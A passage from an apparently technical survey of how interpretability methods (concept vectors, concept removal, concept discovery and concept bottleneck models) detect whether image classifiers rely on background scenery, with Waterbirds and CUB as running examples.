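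An analyst can also check a finished vector by sorting pictures by how closely their activations align with it, as Kim and colleagues do. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that the vector had picked up suits and ties. An analyst could likewise sort pictures of birds on plain grey backgrounds by a "water" vector. If ducks and gulls rank highest, the vector has picked up features of the birds themselves.

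### Scenery inside a vector for something else

The same confounding can hide a background cue. Photographs of webbed feet tend to show water, so a vector for "webbed feet" may partly represent water. A high TCAV score for that vector would then look like evidence that the classifier relies on the bird, even though some of the sensitivity is to the water.

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, measured how far concept vectors for objects depend on the objects' surroundings. They used 20 concepts from Pascal VOC, including "bird", and 50 from ImageNetS50, including "goldfinch". Both datasets are general photo collections. The seven networks they tested were three convolutional classifiers, two transformer classifiers and two object detectors.

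Schwalbe and colleagues use vectors that work slightly differently from those in TCAV. Each vector classifies every position in a layer's activation map as concept or not concept, which gives a rough outline of the object. The researchers measure the overlap between this outline and the true one as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They fitted vectors on ordinary photographs, pasted the test objects onto ten types of scene, and compared the overlap on each type with the overlap on arbitrary scenes.

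| Concept | At water | Forest | Indoors | Machine rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | +5.4% | +10.8% | −9.0% | −18.7% |
| Goldfinch | +4.6% | +11.2% | −12.3% | −16.0% |
| Cat | −1.1% | −1.7% | +8.4% | −0.3% |
| Chair | +10.9% | +16.0% | not legible | −34.3% |

The percentages are relative changes in overlap, averaged over the seven networks. A gain doesn't necessarily show that the vector links a concept with a scene, because some scenes make every object easier to outline. Chairs gain more in forests than birds do, probably not because the vector links chairs with trees. Cats are better evidence of a learned association, since their overlap improves indoors, where it falls for most other concepts. The gain for birds in forests probably comes from both a learned association and easier outlining.

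A bias of this kind can come from the photographs that define the concept or from the network's own representation. To tell these sources apart, Schwalbe and colleagues refitted the vectors on pictures with randomised backgrounds, using pasted scenes, patchworks of several scenes and AI-generated scenery. Any bias this removes came from the concept photographs, and the rest may lie in the network. Refitting changed the vectors considerably and removed part of the bias, and one replacement background per picture was enough for useful results. Some remaining bias was to be expected, because Aniraj and colleagues had found in masking experiments that late features at the bird's position still carried information about the scene.

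### Removing the direction

TCAV measures the effect of a tiny nudge. A more demanding check deletes the concept from the activations and looks at what happens to the predictions. For activations *z* and a concept vector *v* of length 1, the usual deletion is

*z′* = *z* − (*v* · *z*) *v*

With *v* = (0.8, 0.6) and *z* = (3, 1), the product *v* · *z* is 3, so *z′* = (0.6, −0.8). A classifier whose final layer has weights (1, 0) uses the water direction, because its score falls from 3 to 0.6 when *z′* replaces *z*. A classifier with the same activations but final-layer weights of (0.6, −0.8) does not use it, because its score stays at 1.

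The result of this test depends heavily on which vector the analyst removes. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed "land" vectors from CLIP's activations for Waterbirds pictures without land. One vector, taken from a linear separator, had a detection score of 0.98, and removing it changed accuracy by 5.6 points. Another, built from averages in a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses the activations as many rarely active features), scored 0.96, but removing it changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. An analyst might conclude from the first vector that the classifier uses the scenery and from the second that it doesn't.

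The benchmark counts such changes as collateral damage, on the assumption that removing a concept shouldn't affect pictures that lack it. That assumption is doubtful for Waterbirds, where pictures without land show water. Water lies in roughly the opposite direction from land, so part of the change may reflect the classifier's real use of the background.

Removing a vector can also fail to reveal a cue that the network uses. In another part of SWORDBENCH, the word "husky" printed across pictures of cats lowered CLIP's accuracy on them by 42%. A linear separator detected the watermark almost perfectly (0.99), yet removing its vector left 83% of the lost accuracy unrecovered. Removing a different vector, the main direction of difference between matched pictures with and without the watermark, recovered all of it, despite a detection score of only 0.83. This advantage disappeared when the pictures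 were not in matched pairs. So if predictions barely change after a removal, the network may not use the cue, or the analyst may have removed the wrong direction.

### Removing the bird along with the background

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite failure, deleting too much. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with 90% of the training birds on matching scenes, removed the background information from its last-layer activations by several methods, and fitted a new final layer to what was left.

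Three of the methods use only the background labels. INLP fits a separator for the background, removes its direction, and repeats until no separator works. RLACE trains a projection that makes the background unpredictable. LEACE computes a transformation that provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the background. Adversarial removal instead trains the model against a second classifier, which is trained to recover the background.

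Holstege and colleagues' method, joint subspace estimation, also uses the bird labels. It fits a background direction and a bird direction at the same time and forces them to be perpendicular. It repeats this to find more directions, and treats a direction as background only if that direction predicts the background better than guessing and better than it predicts the bird.

| Method | Birds on matching scenes | Birds on mismatched scenes | Worst group |
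|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95.2% | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial removal | 95.5% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| INLP | 75.7% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 69.8% | 93.3% | 61.1% |
| RLACE | 66.4% | 94.5% | 57.4% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 90.3% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

The first two columns average the accuracies for waterbirds and landbirds. Without removal, the classifier is 20 points more accurate on matching scenes than on mismatched ones, as expected if it relies on the background. After INLP, LEACE or RLACE, it is 16 to 28 points less accurate on matching scenes, so these methods have reversed the background's effect rather than eliminating it.

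A simplified case shows how that can happen. Let the bird be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the scene +1 for water and −1 for land. Because bird and scene are correlated in training, the direction fitted to the scene might be 0.8 × scene + 0.6 × bird. Removing that direction leaves 0.8 × bird − 0.6 × scene. A waterbird on land then scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, but a waterbird on water scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so a little noise can make the classifier label it "landbird". Using heat maps of influential image regions, Holstege and colleagues found an example in which the classifier, after INLP, used the water behind a waterbird as evidence for "landbird".

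The correlation between birds and backgrounds in the training data causes the problem. When only half the training birds had matching backgrounds, every method in the table and the classifier without removal scored between 87% and 88% on the worst group.

A removal test for reliance can therefore give a false alarm, because accuracy may fall when the procedure deletes information about the bird, even if the classifier never used the scene. Holstege and colleagues checked for this with a language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. They trained it only on examples without two exclamation marks at the end, so it could not learn to rely on that cue. Removing the cue's directions should then not have affected accuracy, but it lowered accuracy for every method except joint subspace estimation. The loss grew with the correlation in the data used to find the directions.

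Joint subspace estimation narrows the gap between matching and mismatched scenes to less than one point, which is good evidence that the directions it removed carried most of the background's influence. This evidence is somewhat weakened by the new final layer, which may also weigh the remaining features differently from the old one. The method also assumes that bird and background occupy perpendicular directions. When Holstege and colleagues violated that assumption in artificial data, the method removed a little of the wanted feature and left a little of the unwanted one, but it still did better than the competing methods.

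Removal also requires a background label and a bird label for every training picture. An analyst with those labels and enough mismatched test pictures can measure the accuracy gap between groups without a concept vector. Removal additionally shows where the cue is located inside the network and provides a way to suppress it.

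## Finding background concepts without naming them first

Unlike TCAV, some methods generate the concepts automatically. The analyst supplies photographs, and usually a classifier, and gets back a list of concepts that may include "water" or "bamboo".

A list of discovered concepts may describe the photographs rather than the classifier. For example, any accurate description of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set would include "water", even if the classifier ignores it. To show that the classifier uses water, a method has to take the prediction into account, or an experimenter has to change the concept and check whether the prediction changes. Some discovery methods use nothing from the classifier, while others use its features, its weights or its individual predictions.

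### Writing a picture as a few words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, which turns pictures and text into vectors (embeddings) that can be compared. The embedding of a picture of a gull over the sea should lie close to some mixture of the embeddings for "gull" and "sea". SpLiCE builds that mixture from a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions.

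Let *z* be the picture's embedding and let the columns of *C* be the embeddings of the words. (Bhalla and colleagues first centre both, because CLIP puts pictures and text in different regions.) SpLiCE finds the weights *w*, none of them negative, that minimise

‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2*λ* · Σ *w*ᵢ

The first term favors mixtures close to the picture. The second penalizes any increase in weight, so most words get exactly zero. If the word embeddings had length 1 and were all perpendicular, each word's weight would be its similarity to the picture minus *λ*, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 0.25, similarities of 0.6 for "gull", 0.4 for "waves" and 0.1 for "sunset" would give weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0. Real word embeddings overlap, so a solver has to find all the weights together. Typically, 5 to 20 words have nonzero weights.

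Bhalla and colleagues describe a class by averaging each word's weight over the pictures in that class. For the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set, the word with the highest average weight was "bamboo", which nobody had suggested.

| Average weight of "bamboo" | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

These weights closely follow the make-up of the dataset. The share of landbirds on land falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test set, and the weight of "bamboo" falls by about the same factor. For waterbirds, the share on land rises tenfold and the weight rises about elevenfold. SpLiCE therefore measures the correlation between bird and scene well, but its calculation doesn't use a bird classifier, so we can't tell from the weights whether a classifier relies on bamboo.

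A word that is common for a class may not describe its photographs correctly, because the words describe the pictures as CLIP encodes them. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the pictures showed real people.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the word weights for Waterbirds, then removed the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds on land barely changed (0.98 to 0.97). This is evidence that the classifier had used the land words. But people chose which words to remove, and there was no comparison with removing an equal number of unrelated words. The classifier's only inputs were also SpLiCE's words, so a ResNet trained on the pixels could rely on the forest more or less heavily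 than this classifier did.

A cue can also be missing from the list because the vocabulary has no word for it or because the mixture fits the picture poorly. By cosine similarity, SpLiCE's mixtures were often no closer to the original embeddings than mixtures of random vectors, though they kept much of the information needed for classification. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, 2025) avoid a fixed vocabulary. They find the main directions in which the embeddings vary, rotate them so that each picture depends strongly on only a few, and look for pictures or phrases that fit each direction. On a standard dataset with a spurious correlation, removing the background directions raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6%.

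### Translating features into sentences

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) uses a small translator network to convert the features of an independently trained classifier, in this case a vision transformer, into input for a language model. The translator is trained on about 14 million captioned pictures, while the classifier and the language model stay unchanged. For each new picture, the language model produces 1,000 sentences, and the most frequent words in them become the explanation.

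For the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, "water" was much more prominent than "bird". In the test set, the two were more balanced, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" also appeared. For landbirds, "water" became prominent only in the test set.

Taghanaki and colleagues present this shift as a success, but it also reveals a limitation. The word counts changed with the set of pictures, even though the classifier and its reliance on water when identifying waterbirds stayed the same. The counts therefore reflect what the pictures show, to the extent that the classifier's features encode it. This is because the translator is trained to reproduce captions, and a caption may mention a lake whether or not the classifier's last layer gives the lake any weight.

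The language model may also add "water" by itself, because captions about ducks often mention it. Counting words over many sentences filters out words the model adds only occasionally, but a word it adds regularly would still appear in many of them. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks for such biases.

They also used the words to repair the classifier. A simple rule, rather than human judgement, flagged every training picture whose most frequent word was not "bird", more than a quarter of the total. They used a heat map to find the region associated with that word, masked it, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures. Accuracy on the group they call the worst rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. Masking random regions gave 91.7%, and MaskTune, which masks influential regions of every picture without naming them, gave 95.2%. With only three runs and reported spreads of 2.5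 to 8 points, these figures don't show that naming the cue helped. After the repair, another group had lower accuracy, at 94.1%.

### Reading the trained weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that methods such as SpLiCE can't determine which correlations a model has learned. Methods that look for patterns in a classifier's mistakes can find a background cue only if it misleads the classifier on some pictures. If every gull in the validation set is over water, relying on water causes no errors there. The paper's method, BEE, examines the classifier's weights instead.

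BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's picture embeddings, with the embedding of each class name as the starting weights. Because CLIP's text embeddings have the same format as these weights, any phrase can be compared with the trained classifier directly. For class *k* and phrase *c*, the score is

*s*(*k*, *c*) = *w*ₖ · *M*(*c*) − min over *k′* of *w*ₖ′ · *M*(*c*)

where *M*(*c*) is the phrase's embedding and *w*ₖ holds the trained weights of the class. Suppose "pond" has a product of 0.30 with the waterbird weights and 0.05 with the landbird weights. Its score is then 0.25 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. A phrase that suits both classes equally, such as "photograph", scores 0 for both.

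The phrases come from automatic captions of the training pictures. A language model and WordNet, a database of word meanings, filter out phrases that name a bird. The program then flags the highest-scoring phrases that remain, with the cutoff where the curve of sorted scores bends. The program therefore labels phrases as spurious automatically, and the labels depend on how well the filter separates birds from everything else.

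Păduraru and colleagues compared the results on Waterbirds with those of SpLiCE and two other methods, B2T and Lg. B2T derives its words from mistakes on validation pictures, while Lg, like SpLiCE, searches for concepts that are unusually common in one class.

| Method | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| B2T | forest, woods, tree, branch | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
| SpLiCE | bamboo, perched, rainforest | flying |
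| Lg | forest, woods, rainforest, tree branch, tree | beach, lake, water, seagull, pond |
| BEE | forest, bamboo, ground, field, log, grass, tree | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond |

SpLiCE missed water in this comparison. BEE found it, but also listed "swimming" and "flying", which may describe the bird's posture rather than the scene. A duck cut out of a lake photograph and pasted into a forest still looks as if it is swimming.

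BEE's score reflects the decision more directly than a word count does, because it is computed from the weights that the classifier applies to every picture. It can still give a false alarm. If CLIP's embeddings for "pond" and "duck" are similar, a classifier that uses only the duck will also have weights that point towards "pond". A high score also doesn't show that training on Waterbirds created the association, because the class name "waterbird" probably resembled "water" before that training. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate CLIP's contribution from that of the training data.

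Păduraru and colleagues provide better evidence through an intervention. They removed all mismatched pictures from the Waterbirds training set and trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes the two classes' weights to be equally similar to each flagged phrase.

| Training without mismatched pictures | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 72.7% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 71.2% |
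| Penalty on random phrases unrelated to the classes | 46.6% | 75.3% |
| Penalty on Lg's phrases | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| Penalty on BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 79.8% |

The random phrases serve as a control, which SpLiCE's experiment lacked. BEE's phrases did 11 points better than the random ones, so they probably capture something the ordinary classifier used. In another experiment, Păduraru and colleagues added the discovered words to the class descriptions that CLIP matches with pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with BEE's words and to 48.1% with those from B2T or SpLiCE. This experiment tests whether the words make good descriptions, but it gives little evidence of what a trained classifier had relied on.

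The clearest evidence that a classifier uses a concept found by BEE comes from ImageNet, where BEE linked "firemen" with the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck". An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. Some of the loss may be because the peafowl is less prominent in the second set, but that wouldn't explain why nearly all of the first classifier's wrong answers were "fire truck".

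These examples confirm particular phrases but don't show how many of the others are false alarms. In one encouraging case, BEE flagged nothing for blond hair in a dataset of celebrity portraits, while SpLiCE and Lg each listed several words. Păduraru and colleagues consider the empty list correct, because female features did not push their model towards either answer.

### Typical patterns behind a class's predictions

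*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents PCX, a method that analyses a trained classifier's predictions on the training pictures of a class. PCX treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept and calculates how much that neuron contributed to the class score for each picture.

The calculation starts at the class score and works backwards. Each neuron's share of the score is called its relevance. This is divided among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they supplied. If a neuron with relevance 2 received inputs of 3 and 1, the neurons that supplied them get 1.5 and 0.5. A neuron that responds strongly to water gets little relevance for "gull" if later layers hardly use its output.

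Each picture now has a list of relevances, and PCX groups similar lists by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The centre of each group is a typical pattern for the class. Dreyer and colleagues call this pattern a prototype, but it summarises whole predictions and is not a stored image patch. For each pattern, an analyst sees the most relevant neurons and the parts of pictures for which those neurons mattered most. The analyst has to name the concepts and judge whether they are spurious.

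For ImageNet's bald eagle, PCX separated eagles flying over water from eagles on branches. The concepts can be hard to name, though. One neuron that mattered for the house finch responded to an "animal on branch", but that label doesn't show how much the branch contributed.

PCX can also flag unusual predictions by subtracting the typical pattern from a picture's relevances. Dreyer and colleagues show a picture of a flamingo for which water mattered more than usual. This comparison can't expose a cue that supports almost every prediction, because that cue is part of the typical pattern. If a classifier always uses water to recognise gulls, a gull over the sea will look normal, so the analyst has to inspect the typical patterns too. Dreyer and colleagues did this and found that a watermark on many training pictures was the most relevant concept for ImageNet's "carton" class.

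A comparison of relevances with plain activations used 20 ImageNet classes. In a ResNet-18, patterns built from relevances matched pictures to the right one of eight related animal classes 66.5% of the time, against about 40% for activations. Another test came closer to measuring what the model uses, by removing the most relevant neurons and recording how far the class score dropped. Relevances had a much smaller advantage on that test (14.2 against 12.5 to 13.1, where higher is better).

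Dreyer and colleagues trained three convolutional networks to identify the 200 species in CUB and used PCX to detect pictures from other datasets. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random CUB picture scores as more typical than a random picture from another dataset.

| Method | AUC against Places scenes (three networks) | Average over four foreign datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PCX | 96.1–98.5% | 98.0% |
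| Classifier's confidence | 88.4–93.9% | 92.0% |
| Energy score | 84.4–97.3% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 80.3–95.9% | 80.8% |

The result for Places suggests that scenery alone rarely produces the pattern of relevances that a bird photograph does, but scenery may still add to the score when a bird is present. Dreyer and colleagues also compared two CUB species, and the concepts they report all concern plumage. Blue mattered only for the Lazuli Bunting, and black-and-white wings with brown mattered more for the Gray-crowned Rosy-Finch. Neither experiment tested whether the classifier relies on the background.

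The detection test also used only one typical pattern per species, so it couldn't separate gulls over water from gulls on land. Using more patterns would be difficult with about thirty training photographs per species, because Gaussian fits become unstable when data are scarce.

### Sparse autoencoders on bird photographs

A sparse autoencoder also represents activations as a mixture of a few directions, but it learns the directions from the network's activations instead of taking them from a list of words. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that some of these directions, or features, represent land and water backgrounds in CLIP. Suppressing selected features improved performance on Waterbirds, with the largest gains in the network's middle layers.

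Most features, however, have little influence on the output. When Joseph and colleagues increased the activations of 12,000 features in a late layer one at a time, only 1,322 of them (11%) changed CLIP's choice of words by more than a set threshold. Some of the others might matter only in combination or represent things the word list didn't cover. Still, finding a "water" feature is weak evidence that the classifier uses it, as with the autoencoder's "land" vector in SWORDBENCH.

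Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures or patches that activate it most. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does this on CUB by checking whether the same annotated concept recurs among a feature's top pictures. A concept the pictures share may not be what activates the feature. CUB's attributes cover only the bird, so a feature for reeds could at best be matched with a trait of birds that live among reeds.

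The patch where a feature is active can also mislead, because the activation may come from elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traces each activation back to the patches that cause it, which in CLIP often differ from the active ones. This method shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the classifier uses it.

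Editing a feature and observing the prediction tests whether the classifier relies on that feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for bird classification. It edits features for traits such as beak shape or plumage colour, and the output changes in predictable ways. The same procedure would work for a feature that responds to water.

When autoencoder features are used to choose training pictures, they only need to describe the pictures correctly, because no classifier exists yet. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way, favouring concepts that are rare in the selection so far but recur among similar pictures. With 10% of the Waterbirds training set chosen this way, a ResNet-50 reached 68.6% on its worst group, compared with 52.3% for a random 10% and 80.1% for the full set.

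Testing discovery methods for false alarms requires classifiers that encode the background but don't rely on it. The networks in which Dhimoila and colleagues found no sign of the Waterbirds correlation may be good candidates, because a method that reported "water" as a spurious cue in them would be wrong.

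## Concept bottlenecks built from bird attributes

The methods described so far explain a classifier that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the classifier, so a user can see which attributes led to the label "Black-billed Cuckoo" and correct any that are wrong. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form and tested it on CUB, using the dataset's bird attributes as concepts.

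### Two stages and three ways to train them

The first stage, *g*, scores each attribute in a picture *x*. The second stage, *f*, predicts the species from those scores, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For CUB, Koh and colleagues used the convolutional network Inception-v3 as *g* and a single linear layer as *f*. Each species therefore has one weight per attribute, and its score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores.

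In the independent version, *g* learns attributes from pictures while *f* learns species from the true attributes, and the two stages meet only at test time. In the sequential version, *g* learns in the same way, but *f* then learns species from the scores that *g* predicts, mistakes included. The joint version trains both stages at once by minimising

species loss + *λ* · Σ attribute losses

where each loss measures how far the predictions are from the truth and the sum runs over all the attributes. With *λ* near zero, the attributes stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. With a very large *λ*, it approaches the sequential version. Joint training is the only arrangement of the three in which mistakes about the species can reshape the attribute scores.

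On ordinary CUB photographs, the standard network misidentified 17.5% of test birds. The joint bottleneck misidentified 19.9%, the independent one 24.0% and the sequential one 24.3%. All three bottlenecks predicted attributes well, with average errors between 3.1% and 3.4%.

### One attribute list per species

Those low attribute errors depend on how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. CUB's raw attribute answers are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the majority answer for its species. If workers reported black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". They also dropped attributes that too few species had after the vote, which left 112 of the original 312. Because of the vote, all photographs of a species have the same attribute list, even those that show only the bird's head.

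Saralajew and colleagues compared these class-level labels with the workers' answers for individual photographs and found that the two agree in only about 82% of cases, or about 84% when only answers the workers were certain about are counted. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level labels mark as absent, which can happen when the sexes have different plumage.

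An attribute predictor that correctly predicted what each photograph shows would therefore match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, or somewhat more if some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes. The joint bottleneck that Saralajew and colleagues trained matched the class-level labels 95% of the time and the answers for individual photographs 81% of the time. Much of its apparent accuracy on attributes must therefore come from recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes.

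Any cue that identifies the species is also enough to predict all of its listed attributes. A network that recognised a gull only from the sea behind it could predict all 112 correctly.

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) report that a linear layer given the true class-level attribute list identified the species correctly at least 98.2% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' answers for each photograph, using the same 112 attributes, and the best reached only 37.5% accuracy. Bottlenecks on CUB commonly exceed 70%, so those yes-or-no answers alone can't account for their accuracy. The 37.5% isn't an upper limit, though, because the answers contain errors and omit gradations that a photograph can show, such as an exact shade of orange.

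### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues hoped that a bottleneck would be less sensitive to a misleading background, since the link between attributes and species stays the same when the background changes. They tested this by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto scenes from Places. In the training set, each species has its own randomly chosen category of scene, so every Black-billed Cuckoo appears on a forest path. In the test set, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoo appears in a coffee shop. The resulting dataset, TravelingBirds, is a harsher test than Waterbirds, where half of the test birds keep a matching scene.

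| Model | Species error, ordinary CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Attribute error, ordinary CUB | Attribute error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network does best on ordinary photographs and worst on TravelingBirds, where the bottlenecks beat it by 13 to 14.5 points. But the bottlenecks still misidentify about half of the birds there, and their attribute error roughly doubles, from about four wrong attributes per bird to about eight out of 112.

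The two datasets required separately trained networks, so the increase in error doesn't measure background reliance alone. Pasted birds may also be harder to identify. Testing the same networks on new birds pasted onto the training scenes would separate the two effects. The comparison between models on TravelingBirds is more reliable because all four trained on pasted birds.

Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing attributes. Each attribute appears in front of several kinds of scene, which weakens its correlation with any one of them. Suppose that the cuckoo and 19 other species have brown wings, and that every species has the same number of photographs. In training, "forest path" has a correlation of 1 with "Black-billed Cuckoo" but only about 0.21 with "brown wings", because the other brown-winged birds appear in front of other scenes.

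However, the background still determines every attribute in the training set, because each scene belongs to one species and each species has one attribute list. A network could take the shortcut of learning which twenty scenes go with brown wings, although the colour of the wing is a simpler cue. This may be why the attribute predictors do better than the standard network but still make twice as many mistakes as they do on ordinary photographs.

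Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the background changes, and they don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help. An attribute found in only one species would be as strongly correlated with the background as the species itself. Dropping rare attributes therefore probably helped the bottlenecks here, although that wasn't the purpose.

Real habitats are also less favourable to bottlenecks than the random pairing of species and scenes in TravelingBirds. Sharing an attribute among species weakens its link with the scenery only if those species live in different places. For example, the species with CUB's "hooked seabird bill" attribute appear against unrelated scenes in TravelingBirds, but many of them appear near water in the original photographs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bottlenecks resist one artificial kind of background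 cue, but weaker evidence that they resist the kind found in ordinary bird photographs.

### Scenery under a bird attribute's name

CUB's attributes describe only the bird, so water in the background can only affect the prediction by changing the score of an attribute such as "hooked seabird bill". The explanation will then list the bill without mentioning the water.

As a made-up example, suppose this attribute has a weight of 3 for "gull" and the sea raises its score. A sparrow in a forest might score 0.1, which adds 0.3 to the total for "gull". The same sparrow over the sea might score 0.6, which adds 1.8. Someone reading the explanation would see the wrong score for the bill and conclude that the network had misjudged the bird's shape. Correcting the score by hand would fix the prediction without revealing that the sea had caused the error.

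Background influence is harder to detect when a gull is photographed over the sea. The water might raise the gull's hooked-bill score from 0.7 to 0.95, and since the bird does have a hooked bill, the explanation would look better. In ordinary test photographs, birds mostly appear in their usual habitat, so background influence would tend to produce correct attributes and cause visible mistakes only when the scene is misleading.

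Researchers usually discuss this kind of hidden information under the name of leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let *Cᵢ* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉᵢ* the model's representation of it and *Y* the label. Task leakage occurs when

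*I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Putting another concept *Cⱼ* in place of *Y* gives inter-concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a score for each type.

Leakage is possible because a true attribute is either yes or no, while a score can take any value in between. A network could give orange beaks a score of 0.95 over water and 0.85 in woodland. Both mean "orange beak" to a reader, but the second stage can use the difference. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make the general point that a unit that predicts a concept may still encode more than that concept.

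Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They used knee X-rays labelled with arthritis severity from 0 to 3. Predicting severity from the true value of one concept gave typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 with all ten concepts. Its one score must therefore have encoded much more than the named concept. The independent version did about as badly as the true concept, as expected, because its first stage was never trained on the severity grades.

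Rounding the scores to yes or no does little to fix this problem on CUB. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the attribute scores of a joint bottleneck trained on class-level labels. It identified 69.0% of the birds from the exact scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones. The pattern of yeses and noes is close to a species code, so rounding keeps most of the information.

Leakage and background reliance are also different properties. Leaked information can come from the bird itself, such as the exact shade of its wing. Conversely, a concept score could depend entirely on the background yet leak nothing, if it matched the true attribute in every photograph.

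### Where attribute scores get their evidence

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, use the term locality for a property that leakage measures miss. A concept score has locality if it depends only on the part of the picture where the concept would be visible, so a score for tail colour should depend on the tail. They first tested this on artificial pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. Changes elsewhere in the picture could still strongly alter a score, by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 in seven-layer networks with perfect accuracy. These were worst-case changes, chosen to alter the score as much as possible, but they show that a network can depend on irrelevant pixels even when it has no shortcut to learn.

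For bird photographs, the earliest evidence comes from heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both joint and independent bottlenecks, and that three kinds of heat map for "leg color" all missed the leg. They suspect that existing heat-map methods may be ill-suited to bottlenecks, so the missed leg could be an error in the heat maps rather than in the bottleneck.

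Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned these examples into a benchmark. They draw a 90-by-90-pixel box around the hottest point of an attribute's heat map and check whether the annotated body part lies inside. For standard bottlenecks built on eight networks, the part was inside the box only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. The three transformers scored lowest, possibly because they mix information freely across the image, although the heat maps may also be less reliable for them.

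Removing a body part from the photograph tests a concept prediction without a heat map. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the score for "gray forehead" fell from 86.4% to 82.7% when the bird's head was removed. In an example from Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher's *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, a network still confidently predicted the colour, length and shape of a bill after the researchers edited it out of the photograph. Two of those three predictions remained when they removed the whole head.

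Raman and colleagues did this systematically on CUB. They blacked out the area around the body part an attribute describes, such as the tail for tail colour, and measured the change in the attribute's score. They then did the same with unrelated parts. Hiding the relevant part changed the score by 0.113 on average, hardly more than the 0.107 for unrelated parts.

The problem also occurs without CUB's attribute labels. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, studied bottlenecks that take their concepts from a language model and need no human attribute labels for training. When they blacked out the body part that a concept describes, two earlier models kept 87% and 90% of the concept's score on average. Their own model, designed to improve locality, still kept 79%.

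### Attributes that stand in for each other

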